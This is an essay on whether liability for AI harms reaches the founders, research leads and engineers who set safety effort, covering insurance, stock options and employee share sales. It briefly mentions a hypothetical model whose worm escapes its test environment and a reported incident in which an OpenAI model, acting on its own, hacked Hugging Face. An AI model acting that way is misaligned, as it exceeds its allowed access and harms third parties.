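# Whether Liability Costs Reach the People Who Decide AI Safety Effort

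## How liability is meant to make a company careful

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. Someone injured by a company can sue it in civil court, and if they win, the court orders the company to pay damages, a sum that should match the loss. Lawyers call this area of law tort law. It covers car makers, hospitals and demolition crews, and it already covers companies that build large AI models, without any special statute. A company's firm-level liability consists of the damages, settlements and fines that fall on the company rather than on a named person.

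Damages compensate victims, but they also give a company a reason to be careful beforehand. The Harvard law professor Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, thinks that only this second purpose can still justify the system, since victims can buy accident insurance and lawsuits are an expensive way to pay them. For AI, the hope is that the prospect of paying damages will raise a developer's safety effort, meaning the time, staff and computing power it uses, and the delay it accepts, to make a model less likely to cause harm. That hope matters a good deal in the United States, where Congress had still not regulated AI in November 2026, as Swenson (2026) reported in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*.

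### Negligence and strict liability

Under the rule of negligence, a company pays for an accident, however bad, only if it failed to take reasonable care, also called due care. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that a developer owes this care to anyone its work foreseeably endangers, customer or not. Judges look at precedent, expert opinion, safety statutes and what the rest of the industry does, so a developer that skipped a test all its rivals run would have to justify the omission. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, researchers ask a new model to write a computer worm, which escapes the test environment and damages millions of machines. The owners of those machines would have to show that the company's containment fell short of reasonable care.

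Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it took every sensible precaution. Courts apply this rule only to a short list of activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area or keeping wild animals, and to some defective products. Shavell notes that under American product law, a manufacturer is strictly liable for defects, while something close to negligence governs unsafe designs and missing warnings. Van der Merwe and colleagues thought that courts could conceivably treat releasing a very capable model as an abnormally dangerous activity, but that judges are slow to add to that list. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, doubts that American courts will hold AI makers strictly liable under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*. Negligence is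 therefore the safer guess for most American cases. In Europe, a product-liability directive due in December 2026 will make it easier to claim compensation for defective commercial AI software.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that might cause one accident that would cost other people $100 million. The developer can test the model lightly, thoroughly or exhaustively. All the figures here are invented.

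| Testing | Cost of testing | Chance of the accident | Expected harm | Testing plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | $1 million | 6% | $6 million | $7 million |
| Thorough | $3 million | 2% | $2 million | $5 million |
| Exhaustive | $6 million | 1% | $1 million | $7 million |

Expected harm is the size of the harm multiplied by its probability, which gives the average cost of the accident per release over many similar releases. If nobody can sue, the developer considers only the cost of testing and tests lightly. Under strict liability, it has to count the costs in the last column, so thorough testing becomes its cheapest choice. Moving from light to thorough testing costs another $2 million and removes $4 million of expected harm. Moving from thorough to exhaustive testing costs $3 million more and removes only $1 million.

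In the deterrence theory of liability, someone who must pay for expected harm keeps spending on precaution until the next dollar would prevent less than a dollar of harm. In Shavell's notation, *x* is spending on care, *p(x)* is the chance of an accident at that level of care, and *h* is the harm. The best level of care minimizes *x + p(x)h*, which leaves some risk in place. Exhaustive testing that would halve the remaining chance of an accident is still not worthwhile if it costs more than the expected harm it would prevent.

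A negligence rule also leads the developer to choose thorough testing. If the court treats thorough testing as due care, a developer that tests lightly still faces a total cost of $7 million, but one that tests thoroughly pays $3 million for the tests and owes nothing if an accident happens anyway. Victims bear the remaining 2% risk. The court's job is harder, though, because it must determine how much testing the developer did and how much it should have done. Under strict liability, it must determine only the cause and size of the loss.

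Small changes to the example can reverse this result. Suppose liability is strict but victims prove their case only two times in five. Light testing then costs the developer $3.4 million in total and thorough testing costs $3.8 million, so the developer tests lightly. Van der Merwe and colleagues give reasons to expect similar problems of proof with AI. For example, someone whose bank login is stolen may never learn that the criminal used a model, let alone which one.

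If the harm is instead $1 billion, exhaustive testing becomes the best choice, at a total cost of $16 million against $23 million for thorough testing. But a developer with only $100 million in assets cannot lose more than that, so its own costs are the same as in the table and it still chooses thorough testing. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof, meaning that it could not pay the full damages, so losses beyond its assets do not deter it.

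Court errors can also lead a company to take more care than is best for society. Shavell gives an example in which judges have a one-in-three chance of rating moderate care as no care, and the same chance of rating it as high care. Moderate care is best for society, but the injurer chooses high care because a wrong finding of negligence would make it pay for the whole loss, while extra care costs little. He suspects that courts may have particular trouble setting due care for firms with new technology. Such trouble would not necessarily make developers less careful.

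### Why the employer pays

An accident at an AI developer would start with something that people did or failed to do, but the law places most of the liability on the company. Under the doctrine of vicarious liability, an employer is liable for harm its employees cause in their work. This is partly because an engineer who contributed to a $100 million accident could pay only a small fraction of the damages, and so is in effect judgment-proof.

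Liability also works through the company's control over its employees. A company that expects to pay for harm can reduce it through hiring, instructions and scheduling, and it may know better than any court whether an employee behaved sensibly. Shavell argues that where managers can watch the work, they will insist on the care that keeps the company's expected costs down, even if they have to pay the employee extra for it. Where they cannot watch, they rely on punishing bad outcomes by demoting, firing or suing the person responsible. The punishment cannot exceed what the employee has to lose, so the employee will generally take less care than is best. Shavell had ordinary large firms in mind, but research work seems close to the second case, because managers often cannot judge it by watching.

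### Insurance and moral hazard

A company can also buy liability insurance. It pays a regular fee (the premium), and the insurer covers damages the company comes to owe. The company usually pays the first part of any loss itself (the deductible), and the insurer pays no more than a fixed maximum (the policy limit). By Shavell's count, insurers made more than 90% of all liability payments to American accident victims in 1990. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, nobody outside the AI developers knew in 2024 how much liability insurance they carried. Anthropic has since warned investors that a severe AI incident might exceed the capacity or expertise of the insurance industry (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026).

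If an insurer will pay for an accident, the company has less reason to prevent it. Economists call this moral hazard. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, ties its size mainly to the policy limit in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025). More cover could lead to a larger loss of care. If the developer in the table had full cover, at a premium that stayed the same however much it tested, it would go back to light testing.

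If insurers can see how careful a customer is, they can charge careless customers more. Shavell's example is a building owner who faces a possible $1 million liability for fire. Extinguishers would cut the chance of a fire from 5% to 1%, so an insurer that can inspect the building lowers the premium by $40,000 once the owner installs them. Even with full insurance, the owner then buys extinguishers whenever they cost less than $40,000, which is the right decision for everyone.

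An insurer that cannot observe how careful a customer is has to leave the customer bearing part of any loss, so that the customer still has a reason to take care. Suppose the developer's policy has no deductible and a limit of $40 million, which leaves it facing $60 million of the $100 million accident. Moving from light to thorough testing cuts the chance of the accident by four percentage points, which is worth $2.4 million to the developer. Thorough testing costs an extra $2 million, so the developer does it. If the limit were $60 million, the same reduction in risk would be worth only $1.6 million to the developer, and it would stay with light testing. This loss of incentive is called insurance dilution. Trout lists other ways insurers can counter it, including monitoring customers and refusing to cover those who ignore safety standards. He argues that under the right conditions insurers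 can even make a company more careful than liability alone would.

### What outsiders can see of safety effort

Much of this depends on whether an outsider can tell care from carelessness. A court can find out how fast a driver was going, but it will struggle to learn how often the driver usually checks the mirror. As Shavell points out, the negligence rule therefore gives drivers a reason to watch their speed but little reason to check the mirror. Much of the safety effort at an AI developer is also hard for a court to observe. A judge can establish whether the company ran a particular evaluation before release, but will find it much harder to establish whether the researchers searched thoroughly for ways the model could fail, or took an odd result seriously when the launch date was near.

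Van der Merwe and colleagues observe that many leading researchers have close professional and social ties to the companies, which limits how much expert witnesses can help. They also see a perverse incentive in negligence law. A developer that investigates a risk and records its findings creates evidence that a plaintiff may later use against it, so the cautious legal strategy may be to investigate less. Strict liability would remove that worry, since the developer would be liable regardless of what its files contained.

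It would not help an insurer that has to set a premium before any accident has happened. An insurer could ask for a list of the tests a developer ran, much as a fire inspector can count extinguishers. Judging the quality of those tests is more like judging how cautiously workers handle flammable liquids, Shavell's own example of care that an insurer would struggle to check. Trout, who is more hopeful about insurers than most, accepts that they find it harder to judge how carefully a customer works than how much of a risky activity the customer does.

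### The claims, and who pays them

OpenAI has faced the most lawsuits so far. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued the company on 14 October 2026, chiefly alleging that it falsely told the public its products were safe. They also brought claims about children's data and about AI agents that commit computer crimes. The claim about agents relies on a July incident in which an OpenAI model, acting on its own, hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face. Private plaintiffs filed five more complaints the same week, and *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (Gibson, 2026) lists product liability, negligence, invasion of privacy and wrongful death among their claims. Some earlier suits also name the chief executive, Sam Altman. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that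 another developer, Character.AI, has settled, and that courts have refused to extend to chatbots the American statute that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Some suits do not fit the deterrence model well. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that a group of nonprofits asked a California court in November to stop five companies from developing new models, and that an antitrust suit from September accuses four companies of illegally agreeing to slow down.

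The worked example treated "the developer" as a single decision-maker who pays for the accident and also chooses the testing. In a company, these roles are separate. The company pays when a claim for damages succeeds, so it saves the $4 million of expected harm that thorough testing removes. But an executive or a research lead, with a salary, some shares and a launch date, decides whether to spend another $2 million on tests and perhaps hold back the release while they run. How much does the company's $4 million saving affect that person?

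## How a company's loss becomes a person's loss

Scholars of corporate liability broadly agree with Shavell that an employer will pass the pressure of liability on to its staff. Arlen and Kraakman argue in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (1997) that if everyone were rational and could pay for the harm they caused, the law could deal with individuals directly and would seldom need to hold the company liable. In practice it does need to, because employees have limited means, because the state may find it expensive to identify the employee at fault, and because some people do not respond rationally to a small chance of a large penalty.

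Liability pressure changes how staff work only if the company expects to pay, its managers want to avoid paying, and those managers have enough power over the staff to change their work. Arlen and Kraakman say they mostly assume that managers aim at profit. The other conditions depend on what employees own and what their managers can see.

### When it makes no difference who is liable

Suppose an engineer with $200,000 in savings carelessly deletes a customer's data, costing the customer $20,000. If the law makes the engineer pay, the engineer and the company can agree beforehand that the company will cover such losses, perhaps in return for a slightly lower salary. If the law makes the company pay, they can agree that the engineer will reimburse it. They can agree to any split of the loss under either rule, so the engineer has no obvious reason to be more careful under one than the other.

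This is the neutrality result. It is related to the Coase theorem, the idea that people who can bargain at no cost will reach an efficient arrangement regardless of where the law first places a loss. According to Sykes's *The Economics of Vicarious Liability* (1984), the result holds only if the employee can pay any judgment in full and the two sides can negotiate and enforce their agreement at low cost.

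Neutrality does not guarantee careful work, but the company can usually get it if it can see what the engineer does. It can order daily backups and dismiss anyone who skips them. Sykes explains that this is effective because the engineer who skips a backup loses the job whether or not any data is lost, so a modest penalty is enough, and an engineer who follows the rule runs no risk. If the two sides can contract freely, the company can see the work and the employee can pay, it makes little difference which of them is held liable.

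In practice, employers don't always pass even small losses on to the employees who caused them. American common law lets an employer recover damages from the employee who was at fault, but Sykes cites studies from the 1940s and 1950s which found that employers very rarely try. Suing an employee may well cost more than it brings in.

### What an employee can lose

For large accidents, it matters a great deal who is liable. If only an engineer with $500,000 were liable for the $100 million accident in the earlier example, the company and the engineer together would avoid paying the other $99.5 million. At a 2% chance of an accident, that saves them an average of about $2 million per release. Sykes points out that a company and its employee may then deliberately leave the risk with the one who cannot pay. In *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*, a survey of this literature, Kraakman (1998)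 notes that the company would also have no reason to press for more care. Its only liability cost would be the extra wages that compensate the engineer for a small personal risk.

Once the company is liable, the engineer's modest savings are a serious problem only if the company can't observe the work and has to reward and punish outcomes instead. Outcomes depend partly on luck, so most careless engineers will go unpunished and a careful one will occasionally be punished. Sykes adds that risk-averse people want extra pay for accepting such terms, so the company may choose weaker incentives even when the employee is rich. Spot checks help, but engineers can still cut some corners unnoticed.

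*Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1993) gives an example in which an employee has limited wealth and the company cannot observe whether the employee takes care. The employee might cause a $500,000 accident, for which the company would be strictly liable. Taking care requires effort equivalent to $2,000 for the employee and cuts the chance of the accident from 4% to 1%, which reduces expected harm by $15,000. The most the company can do after an accident is withhold the employee's wages of about $32,300. Taking care lowers the chance of losing those wages by three percentage points, which is worth about $970 to the employee. That is less than the $2,000 of effort, so the employee takes no care, even though the company stands to lose $500,000. The employee would need to have about $67,000 at stake for care to be worthwhile.

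Polinsky and Shavell show that if the company can make an accident cost the employee as much as it costs the victims, an employee who is indifferent to risk will choose the right level of care, even if the company can't observe it. But the employee would need substantial assets that the company could seize. In another of their illustrations, the amount is $939,000 when the possible harm is $1 million and the job has to pay about $50,000 to attract anyone.

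Polinsky and Shavell argue that making a company pay more than the harm it caused achieves nothing if it already pays in full, because it is already using every means it has to make its staff take care, and higher damages don't give it new ones. A penalty that the company cannot impose itself may work better. If the state could fine the employee in their example $100,000, the employee would take care. The company's total cost would fall from $50,000 to $38,000, even after it raised wages to compensate for the risk of the fine, so it should want the state to have this power. Segerson and Tietenberg (1992) suggest prison as a second-best sanction for people with too few assets for fines to work.

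A company can also give its employees more to lose by paying them above the market rate, which economists call an efficiency wage. Arlen and Kraakman think this is of limited use. The company has to pay the higher wage to everyone who does the job, including those who would have been careful anyway, and the prospect of losing it has little effect on someone who expects to be out of work soon.

The company may be judgment-proof too, and a low chance of being caught makes that problem worse. Coffee (1981), in *No Soul to Damn*, calls this the deterrence trap. In his example, a company worth $10 million can gain $1 million by breaking the law, with an 8% chance of being caught. The fine would have to be $12.5 million to cancel the expected gain, which is more than the company can pay. Coffee adds that a company will not watch its staff very hard if courts cannot threaten it with a large enough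 loss.

### Managers with aims of their own

Managers run the company, and some of them want things other than low costs. The analysis so far has left this out by treating the company as a single owner who wants to keep costs down. Arlen and Kraakman concede in a footnote that managers of publicly traded companies bear much of the cost of prevention but do not directly bear the expected liability. A safety test takes up a manager's budget and time now, while shareholders pay any damages later. Arlen and Kraakman still think such managers care enough about profits for the paper's analysis to hold in general.

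Coffee is much less confident. He describes a middle manager who can meet a profit target only by breaking the law. If the manager breaks it, there is a 40% chance that the company is caught, a risk the company would presumably never accept. If the manager obeys it, there is a 50% chance of being fired for missing the target. The manager breaks the law because being fired would hurt directly, while the company's conviction would hurt the manager only indirectly. Coffee believed that most corporate crime began at this level, because head offices set targets and left the methods to the divisions. He was writing about chemical dumping and rigged emissions tests, but a developer that fixes a launch date and leaves the testing to a team has a similar structure.

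Ambition and loyalty can have the same effect as fear. A candidate for promotion may take risks to have a record year, and engineers may become so attached to a project that they suppress bad safety findings. Coffee also cites role-playing experiments in which businesspeople made riskier decisions in small groups than they did alone, perhaps because groups are more optimistic about overcoming difficulties. These experiments are fairly weak evidence of how people behave when real careers are at stake.

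Arlen and Kraakman observe that a company may promote someone for a profitable year but be unable to demote them when the liability arrives later, because it cannot tell who was responsible or because the person has left. Free-market economists reply that a company with enough at stake will design its pay and controls to prevent this. Coffee answers that employees can hide some misconduct even from a company that is looking for it.

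People may also weigh the risks badly. *Private Litigation and the Deterrence of Corporate Misconduct* (Cox 1997) gives the example of a manager who will get a $50,000 bonus if she meets a sales target, which she can do only by fixing prices with competitors. If she does, she has a 10% chance of being caught, which would cost her $1.2 million in fines and lost earnings. If she stays honest, she has a 50% chance of being fired and losing $150,000. Both choices cost her $75,000 on average, but price-fixing is far riskier, so a cautious person would stay honest.

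If she already thinks of the bonus as hers, she is sure to lose it by staying honest, and her only chance of keeping it is to fix prices. Prospect theory, the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people make risky choices, predicts that she will take the risk. She may also treat a 10% risk as no risk, in which case a harsher penalty would do little to stop her. A research lead who thinks of a launch date as settled could see skipping a test in much the same way.

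### Why a company might prefer not to look

Strict liability frees a developer from worrying about what its own files contain only when it is clear whose model caused the harm. When the cause is hard to trace, strict liability can discourage a company from investigating its own staff. Jennifer Arlen made this argument about corporate crime in 1994, and Kraakman's survey extends it to civil suits over harms that are hard to detect.

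Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance that staff at a developer will cut corners on safety and cause $50 million of harm, and a 20% chance that anyone traces the harm to the company. The expected liability is $1 million. An internal audit program would discourage corner-cutting and reduce the chance of harm to 6%, but its records would raise the chance of tracing the harm to 60%. The expected liability would then be $1.8 million. The program would prevent four in ten of these accidents but add $800,000 to the company's expected liability, on top of the cost of the audits.

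The company may also struggle to convince staff that it will investigate every incident, because once an incident has happened, an investigation mostly adds to the company's legal risk. Arlen and Kraakman point out that staff can work this out and may ignore the warning. Hamdani and Klement argue that very harsh penalties on a professional firm can likewise discourage monitoring within it, although people usually assume that the threat of ruin makes a firm vigilant.

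Arlen and Kraakman's preferred remedy is to set a high penalty and reduce it for companies that monitor their staff and report what they find. These companies would still pay a substantial amount, so they would keep a reason to prevent harm. American sentencing guidelines for companies have used a version of this since 1991, though Arlen and Kraakman thought the details gave poor incentives. Coffee (2022) similarly sees the main purpose of corporate criminal liability as giving companies a strong reason to turn in those responsible. This is needed, in his view, because the law can deter senior executives but prosecutors have great trouble identifying and convicting them.

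### Adding up one person's costs and gains

All of this bears on a decider, meaning anyone whose choices set safety effort, such as a founder, a research lead or an engineer. Suppose a decider is considering whether to skip a safety step. A simple comparison is:

- Personal cost = Δp × (h·s·U + J + R)
- Personal gain = s·ΔV + b

Δp is the added chance of a liability event, such as a large damages award, if the decider skips the step. U is the shareholders' loss after insurance, and it cannot exceed the value of the company. s is the decider's share of the company, and h is the chance that the decider still holds those shares when the loss occurs (in Shavell's notation, h stood for harm). J is whatever the decider pays personally, and R is the damage to their career.

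ΔV is the value the company gains from skipping the step, before counting any liability. It includes money saved on testing and any benefit from an earlier launch. The decider gains b in bonus or standing.

The pass-through from shares, h·s·U, is the part of the company's loss that the decider bears as a shareholder. J is often close to zero because, according to Kraakman, well-capitalized companies invariably protect their managers through insurance or by promising to cover their liabilities.

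An invented firm has 50 staff, a value of $400 million and no insurance. Like the developer in the earlier table, it can save $2 million by moving from thorough to light testing, which raises the chance of a $100 million accident from 2% to 6%. So ΔV is $2 million, Δp is 0.04 and U is $100 million. The firm should test thoroughly, since light testing saves $2 million but adds $4 million of expected liability. The table below shows the same choice for three people who work there, with J set at zero.

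| | Founder | Research lead | Engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the company (s) | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Chance of still holding the shares (h) | 90% | 70% | 50% |
| Loss on shares after an accident (h·s·U) | $18 million | $700,000 | $50,000 |
| Career loss after an accident (R) | $2 million | $500,000 | $200,000 |
| **Personal cost of skipping** | **$800,000** | **$48,000** | **$10,000** |
| Gain on shares (s·ΔV) | $400,000 | $20,000 | $2,000 |
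| Bonus or standing (b) | $0 | $40,000 | $15,000 |
| **Personal gain from skipping** | **$400,000** | **$60,000** | **$17,000** |

The founder wants the tests, and the other two would rather skip them. For every $100 the company loses in an accident, the founder can expect to lose $18 on shares and the engineer five cents.

The engineer's small shareholding affects the decision only indirectly, however. A person's share of the company multiplies both the loss and the gain, so its size makes no difference when shares are all that matter. The engineer's shares alone stand to lose $2,000 on average and to gain $2,000. But when the shareholding is small, the decision depends mainly on the bonus and the career risk, which may have little to do with what the accident would cost. Career risk makes up $8,000 of the engineer's $10,000 expected loss.

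Insurance affects these personal costs through U. A policy that paid $40 million of the loss would reduce the founder's cost by $288,000 and the engineer's by $800, but neither reduction would change that person's decision.

If the firm could see who had skipped the tests, it could refuse those people their bonuses, and b would fall to zero. Skipping would then cost the research lead $48,000 for a gain of $20,000, and the engineer $10,000 for a gain of $2,000, so both would run the tests. As in Sykes's argument about backups, a small sum is enough, because people who skip the tests lose the whole bonus even if the accident, which has a 4% chance, never happens. If nobody can check the tests, the firm loses this option.

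The comparison assumes that one person decides whether the tests happen, which is often false in a team. It also leaves out conscience and risk aversion. Many engineers would refuse to endanger strangers for a net gain of $7,000, and some would refuse for any amount. Risk aversion should make a founder with most of their wealth in one company more careful than the averages suggest.

Overconfidence has the opposite effect, because people act on the risk they believe in. If the founder thinks skipping the tests adds one percentage point of risk instead of four, the personal cost the founder expects falls from $800,000 to $200,000. That is half the gain, so the founder skips the tests too. Trout expects this kind of error to be common among AI developers, since the industry is young and full of venture-backed startups, whose founders tend to be optimists.

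## What shareholdings make founders and engineers feel

The firm and shareholdings in the last example were invented. People at the leading AI developers mostly hold smaller fractions of far larger companies, in several forms. The form of their holdings and the chance to sell before a liability loss arrives both affect how much of the loss they feel.

### Shares, restricted stock and options

An ordinary share loses value in proportion to the company. If unexpected damages cut the company's value by 1%, an engineer with $1 million of stock loses $10,000.

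Technology companies also pay staff in restricted stock units, which are promises of shares that "vest", or become the employee's property, only after the employee has stayed for a set time. Employees who leave or are fired lose their unvested stock, so dismissal costs them more.

A stock option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price, usually the market price on the day the company grants the option. Suppose a chief executive has options to buy 10,000 shares at $100 each, which is also the current price. She could rush out a product that is equally likely to raise the price to $130 or to cause an accident that cuts it to $60. The average of the two prices is $95, so someone with 10,000 ordinary shares would lose $50,000 on average and should want her to wait. Her options would be worth $300,000 if the price rose and nothing if it fell, so she would gain $150,000 on average by going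 ahead. She would lose nothing more if the accident were worse and cut the price to $20.

The asymmetry fades once the share price is well above the exercise price. If an engineer's options let her buy at $5, a fall from $100 to $60 would cost her $40 a share, the same as a shareholder. Early employees of a successful AI developer are probably closer to this position, because the company was worth far less when they joined. Options should encourage risk-taking most in people who received them recently, or whose options would pay off only after a large rise in the share price.

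### Options and product recalls

Boards often grant options because they want executives to take more risk. A chief executive can lose their job, income and reputation if a project fails, while most shareholders have money in many other companies and can bear the loss. But options that make an executive bolder about strategy may also make them less careful about safety.

Wowak, Mannor and Wowak (2015), in *Throwing caution to the wind*, looked for this effect in 386 chief executives of public companies regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration, using data from 2004 to 2011. They measured what share of each executive's pay over two years came as options, valued on the day of the grant. Then they checked whether the company recalled any products in the following year, and how many. Companies whose chief executives received more of their pay in options were more likely to have a recall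 and had more of them.

The pay came before the recalls, so the recalls cannot have caused it. But a board that wants fast growth may grant more options and also push products out sooner, and an observational study cannot fully separate the effect of the options from the effect of the board's push for growth. Recalls are also an imperfect measure of carelessness, since a company that looks hard for defects will find more to recall. The result does fit earlier research, mentioned by Morgenson (2015) in *Safety Suffers as Stock Options Propel Executive Pay Packages*, linking heavy option pay to unwise acquisitions and aggressive accounting.

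The link was strongest among chief executives who were new to the job and nearly absent among founders who ran their own companies. In Gilroy's announcement of the study (2015), Adam Wowak suggests that founders may care more about protecting the company than about a large payout. Founders also tend to own a lot of ordinary stock, which exposes them to the full fall in the share price whatever happens to the value of their options. This is mildly reassuring about AI developers that their founders still run. The study covered only chief executives, so it provides little evidence about engineers.

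According to Wowak, options fell from around half of chief executives' pay in the early 2000s to perhaps 15% to 20% by 2015, as companies moved to restricted stock. He thought restricted stock arguably gave a better balance, since its owner loses money when a risk goes wrong, but the study did not test this. He also suggested making executives keep their shares for several years after exercising an option.

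### What a $10 billion loss would cost

Anthropic, which listed its shares in November 2026, has published figures on its founders' holdings. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, reports that each founder owns about 240 million shares. Options make up less than 1% of each stake, so the asymmetry of options hardly affects them. He estimates that each founder owns about 1.4% of the company, counting shares that Anthropic may still have to issue to staff and lenders. New shares sold in the listing probably reduced that to about 1.3%.

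Before the listing, Sataua (2026) reported in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* that Anthropic could be worth between $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion. At $1.75 trillion, the middle of that range, a 1.3% stake is worth about $22.8 billion. If the company had to pay $10 billion in uninsured damages, a co-founder with that stake would lose about $130 million, and an engineer with $5 million of stock would lose about $29,000.

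Each of them would lose the same fraction of their stock, a little under 0.6%. If the stock is most of what they own, the loss might feel about equally serious to both, although one would lose more than 4,000 times as many dollars as the other.

OpenAI is still private, and *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026* (Revell, 2026) reports that its chief executive has ruled out a listing in 2026. Altman owns no OpenAI stock directly. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price* (Dina, 2026) reports that he has only a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" through an old investment by Y Combinator, the startup investor. As a shareholder, he would therefore lose almost nothing from a $10 billion loss and gain almost nothing from a successful launch. He said he does the job because it is interesting and influential and because he wants to leave a mark. If so, he mainly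 has his position and reputation at stake. He also called his decision not to take stock a mistake, partly because it had made people trust him less.

His co-founder Greg Brockman has an estimated fortune of $25.5 billion (Park, 2026, *Chi è Greg Brockman, il cofondatore di OpenAI*). Even if all of it were OpenAI stock, it would be about 3% of the company at its latest valuation of $852 billion. By comparison, Mark Zuckerberg has owned roughly 13% of Meta, a listed rival, in recent years.

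| Holder | Share of the company | Loss on shares if the company pays $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | About 13% | About $1.3 billion |
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI | At most about 3% | At most about $300 million |
| A co-founder of Anthropic | About 1.3% | About $130 million |
| An engineer with $5 million of OpenAI stock | 0.0006% | About $59,000 |
| An engineer with $5 million of Anthropic stock | 0.0003% | About $29,000 |
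| Sam Altman, OpenAI | No direct stake | Close to zero |

The OpenAI engineer loses twice as much as the Anthropic engineer because $5 million of stock is a larger fraction of a less valuable company. As AI companies become more valuable, anyone whose stock is worth a fixed sum therefore loses less from the same damages.

These losses occur only if there is an accident, and a decision about safety effort usually changes only the chance of one. Suppose skipping a month of tests would save Anthropic $50 million but add one percentage point to the chance of the $10 billion loss. The company's expected liability would rise by $100 million, so it should run the tests. If a co-founder skipped them, their shares would lose $1.3 million on average from the added liability and gain $650,000 from the saving, for an expected net loss of $650,000. The engineer's shares would lose $286 on average and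 gain $143. As in the invented firm, a small bonus could easily outweigh the engineer's expected net loss of $143.

Liability losses of this size would also be hard to distinguish from ordinary movements in the share price. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that the shares opened at $111.50 on their first day of trading and closed at $88.30 on 20 November. That fall took about $5.6 billion off the paper value of each co-founder's stake, more than forty times the $130 million that $10 billion in damages would. A founder who judges how well things are going by the share price might barely notice a $130 million loss, though one who calculates expected losses would still count it.

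The company's market value could fall by much more than the damages if investors expected customers to leave or regulators to step in. But shares cannot fall below zero, so a co-founder with $22.8 billion of stock would lose no more of it in a $5 trillion catastrophe than in one that cost just enough to bankrupt the company.

### Selling before the loss arrives

All of these figures assume that people still own their stock when the loss comes. Staff at private companies can often sell earlier in a tender offer, where a buyer offers a set price for their shares. 财联社's *OpenAI据称完成70亿美元员工股票回购* (2026), a Chinese news report, lists three such sales at OpenAI, worth $1.5 billion in 2024, $6.6 billion in October 2025 and about $7 billion in August 2026. Outside investors such as Thrive Capital and SoftBank had bought shares from staff in the past, but in August OpenAI bought the shares itself.

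In either case the sellers keep the cash whatever happens to the company afterwards. An outside investor who buys the shares takes on any future loss. If the company buys them, the remaining shareholders bear that loss, and the company has less cash to pay victims. OpenAI had raised $122 billion in March, so the $7 billion was probably not enough to affect its ability to pay.

The August sale came shortly after the Hugging Face hack in July, and about two months before state attorneys general sued over the hack. OpenAI bought the shares at the same valuation investors had accepted in March. It had been preparing the sale since March, so the unchanged price is weak evidence of how anyone judged the incident. But employees who sold all their stock in August have no financial stake in the lawsuit's outcome.

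When a company goes public, insiders usually have to wait out a lock-up period before they can sell their shares. Anthropic's lock-up was partial. MarketWatch reports that directors, officers and current and former staff other than the founders could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day of trading. At the price on 20 November, those shares were worth nearly $28 billion. Another 1.3 billion shares, including some held by outside investors, become available for sale by 2 February 2027. The rest follow in stages over about a year, and a serious injury lawsuit can easily take longer than that.

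The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* reported beforehand that the company was considering longer lock-ups than usual. Longer lock-ups keep staff financially exposed to accidents for longer, although companies generally use them to keep heavy selling from pushing down the share price.

Employees who can sell their shares do not always do so. In a staff sale at Anthropic earlier in 2026, investors reportedly hoped to buy $5 billion to $6 billion of stock, but employees sold less. 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备* (2026) suggests that some expected a better price after the listing. Staff who are optimistic about their company will tend to keep their shares and stay exposed to its losses, but they may also see the least risk of an accident.

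Early selling weakens the incentive more because outsiders can see little of a developer's safety effort. They can see an earlier launch or lower costs, so the share price may rise soon after a team skips its tests and fall only when something goes wrong. If buyers knew about the skipped tests, they would pay less for the shares, and the sellers would bear the expected loss when they sold.

This can reverse the engineer's small financial reason to be careful. In the example of the skipped month of tests, the engineer's shares gain $143 from the saving and lose $286 on average from the added risk. If the saving raises the share price immediately, and the engineer has less than a 50% chance of still owning the shares when an accident happens, the engineer makes money on average by skipping the tests, even without a bonus. US insider trading law might stop someone who knows of a serious hidden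 defect from selling, but it is much less likely to stop someone who tested less than they could have and doesn't know whether there is a defect.

### Stock that a founder plans to give away

Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give 80% of their stock to charity. Sataua notes that the company's prospectus describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable, and that the founders have not settled when they will give or to whom. A co-founder who thinks of that 80% as already belonging to charity would count only $26 million of the $130 million loss as personal and the other $104 million as a loss to charity.

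It is hard to say whether this makes a founder more careful. Someone with $22.8 billion would live much the same after losing $26 million or even $130 million. But $104 million could pay for a lot of medical research, and a donor who cares about that may mind losing it more than losing private wealth. The same donor would also value the gains from a fast launch more, because 80% of those would go to charity too. The pledge may therefore change how much money matters to a founder overall while leaving the balance between care and speed roughly unchanged.

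Once a founder gives the stock away, the recipient bears its future losses. Lichtenberg reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has put 4.6 million shares into donor-advised funds, charitable accounts whose donors recommend how to spend the money. He still votes those shares but no longer owns them. Under Anthropic's rules, a co-founder could give away 98% of their stock and still help decide how to vote the founders' controlling share. A $10 billion loss would then cost that person about $2.6 million.

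### Stock as a reason to keep quiet

Until 2024, OpenAI used its employees' stock to discourage them from criticizing the company after they left. In May of that year, Vox journalist Kelsey Piper reported that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement that barred them from ever criticizing it or acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars (Piper, quoted in Willison, 2024).

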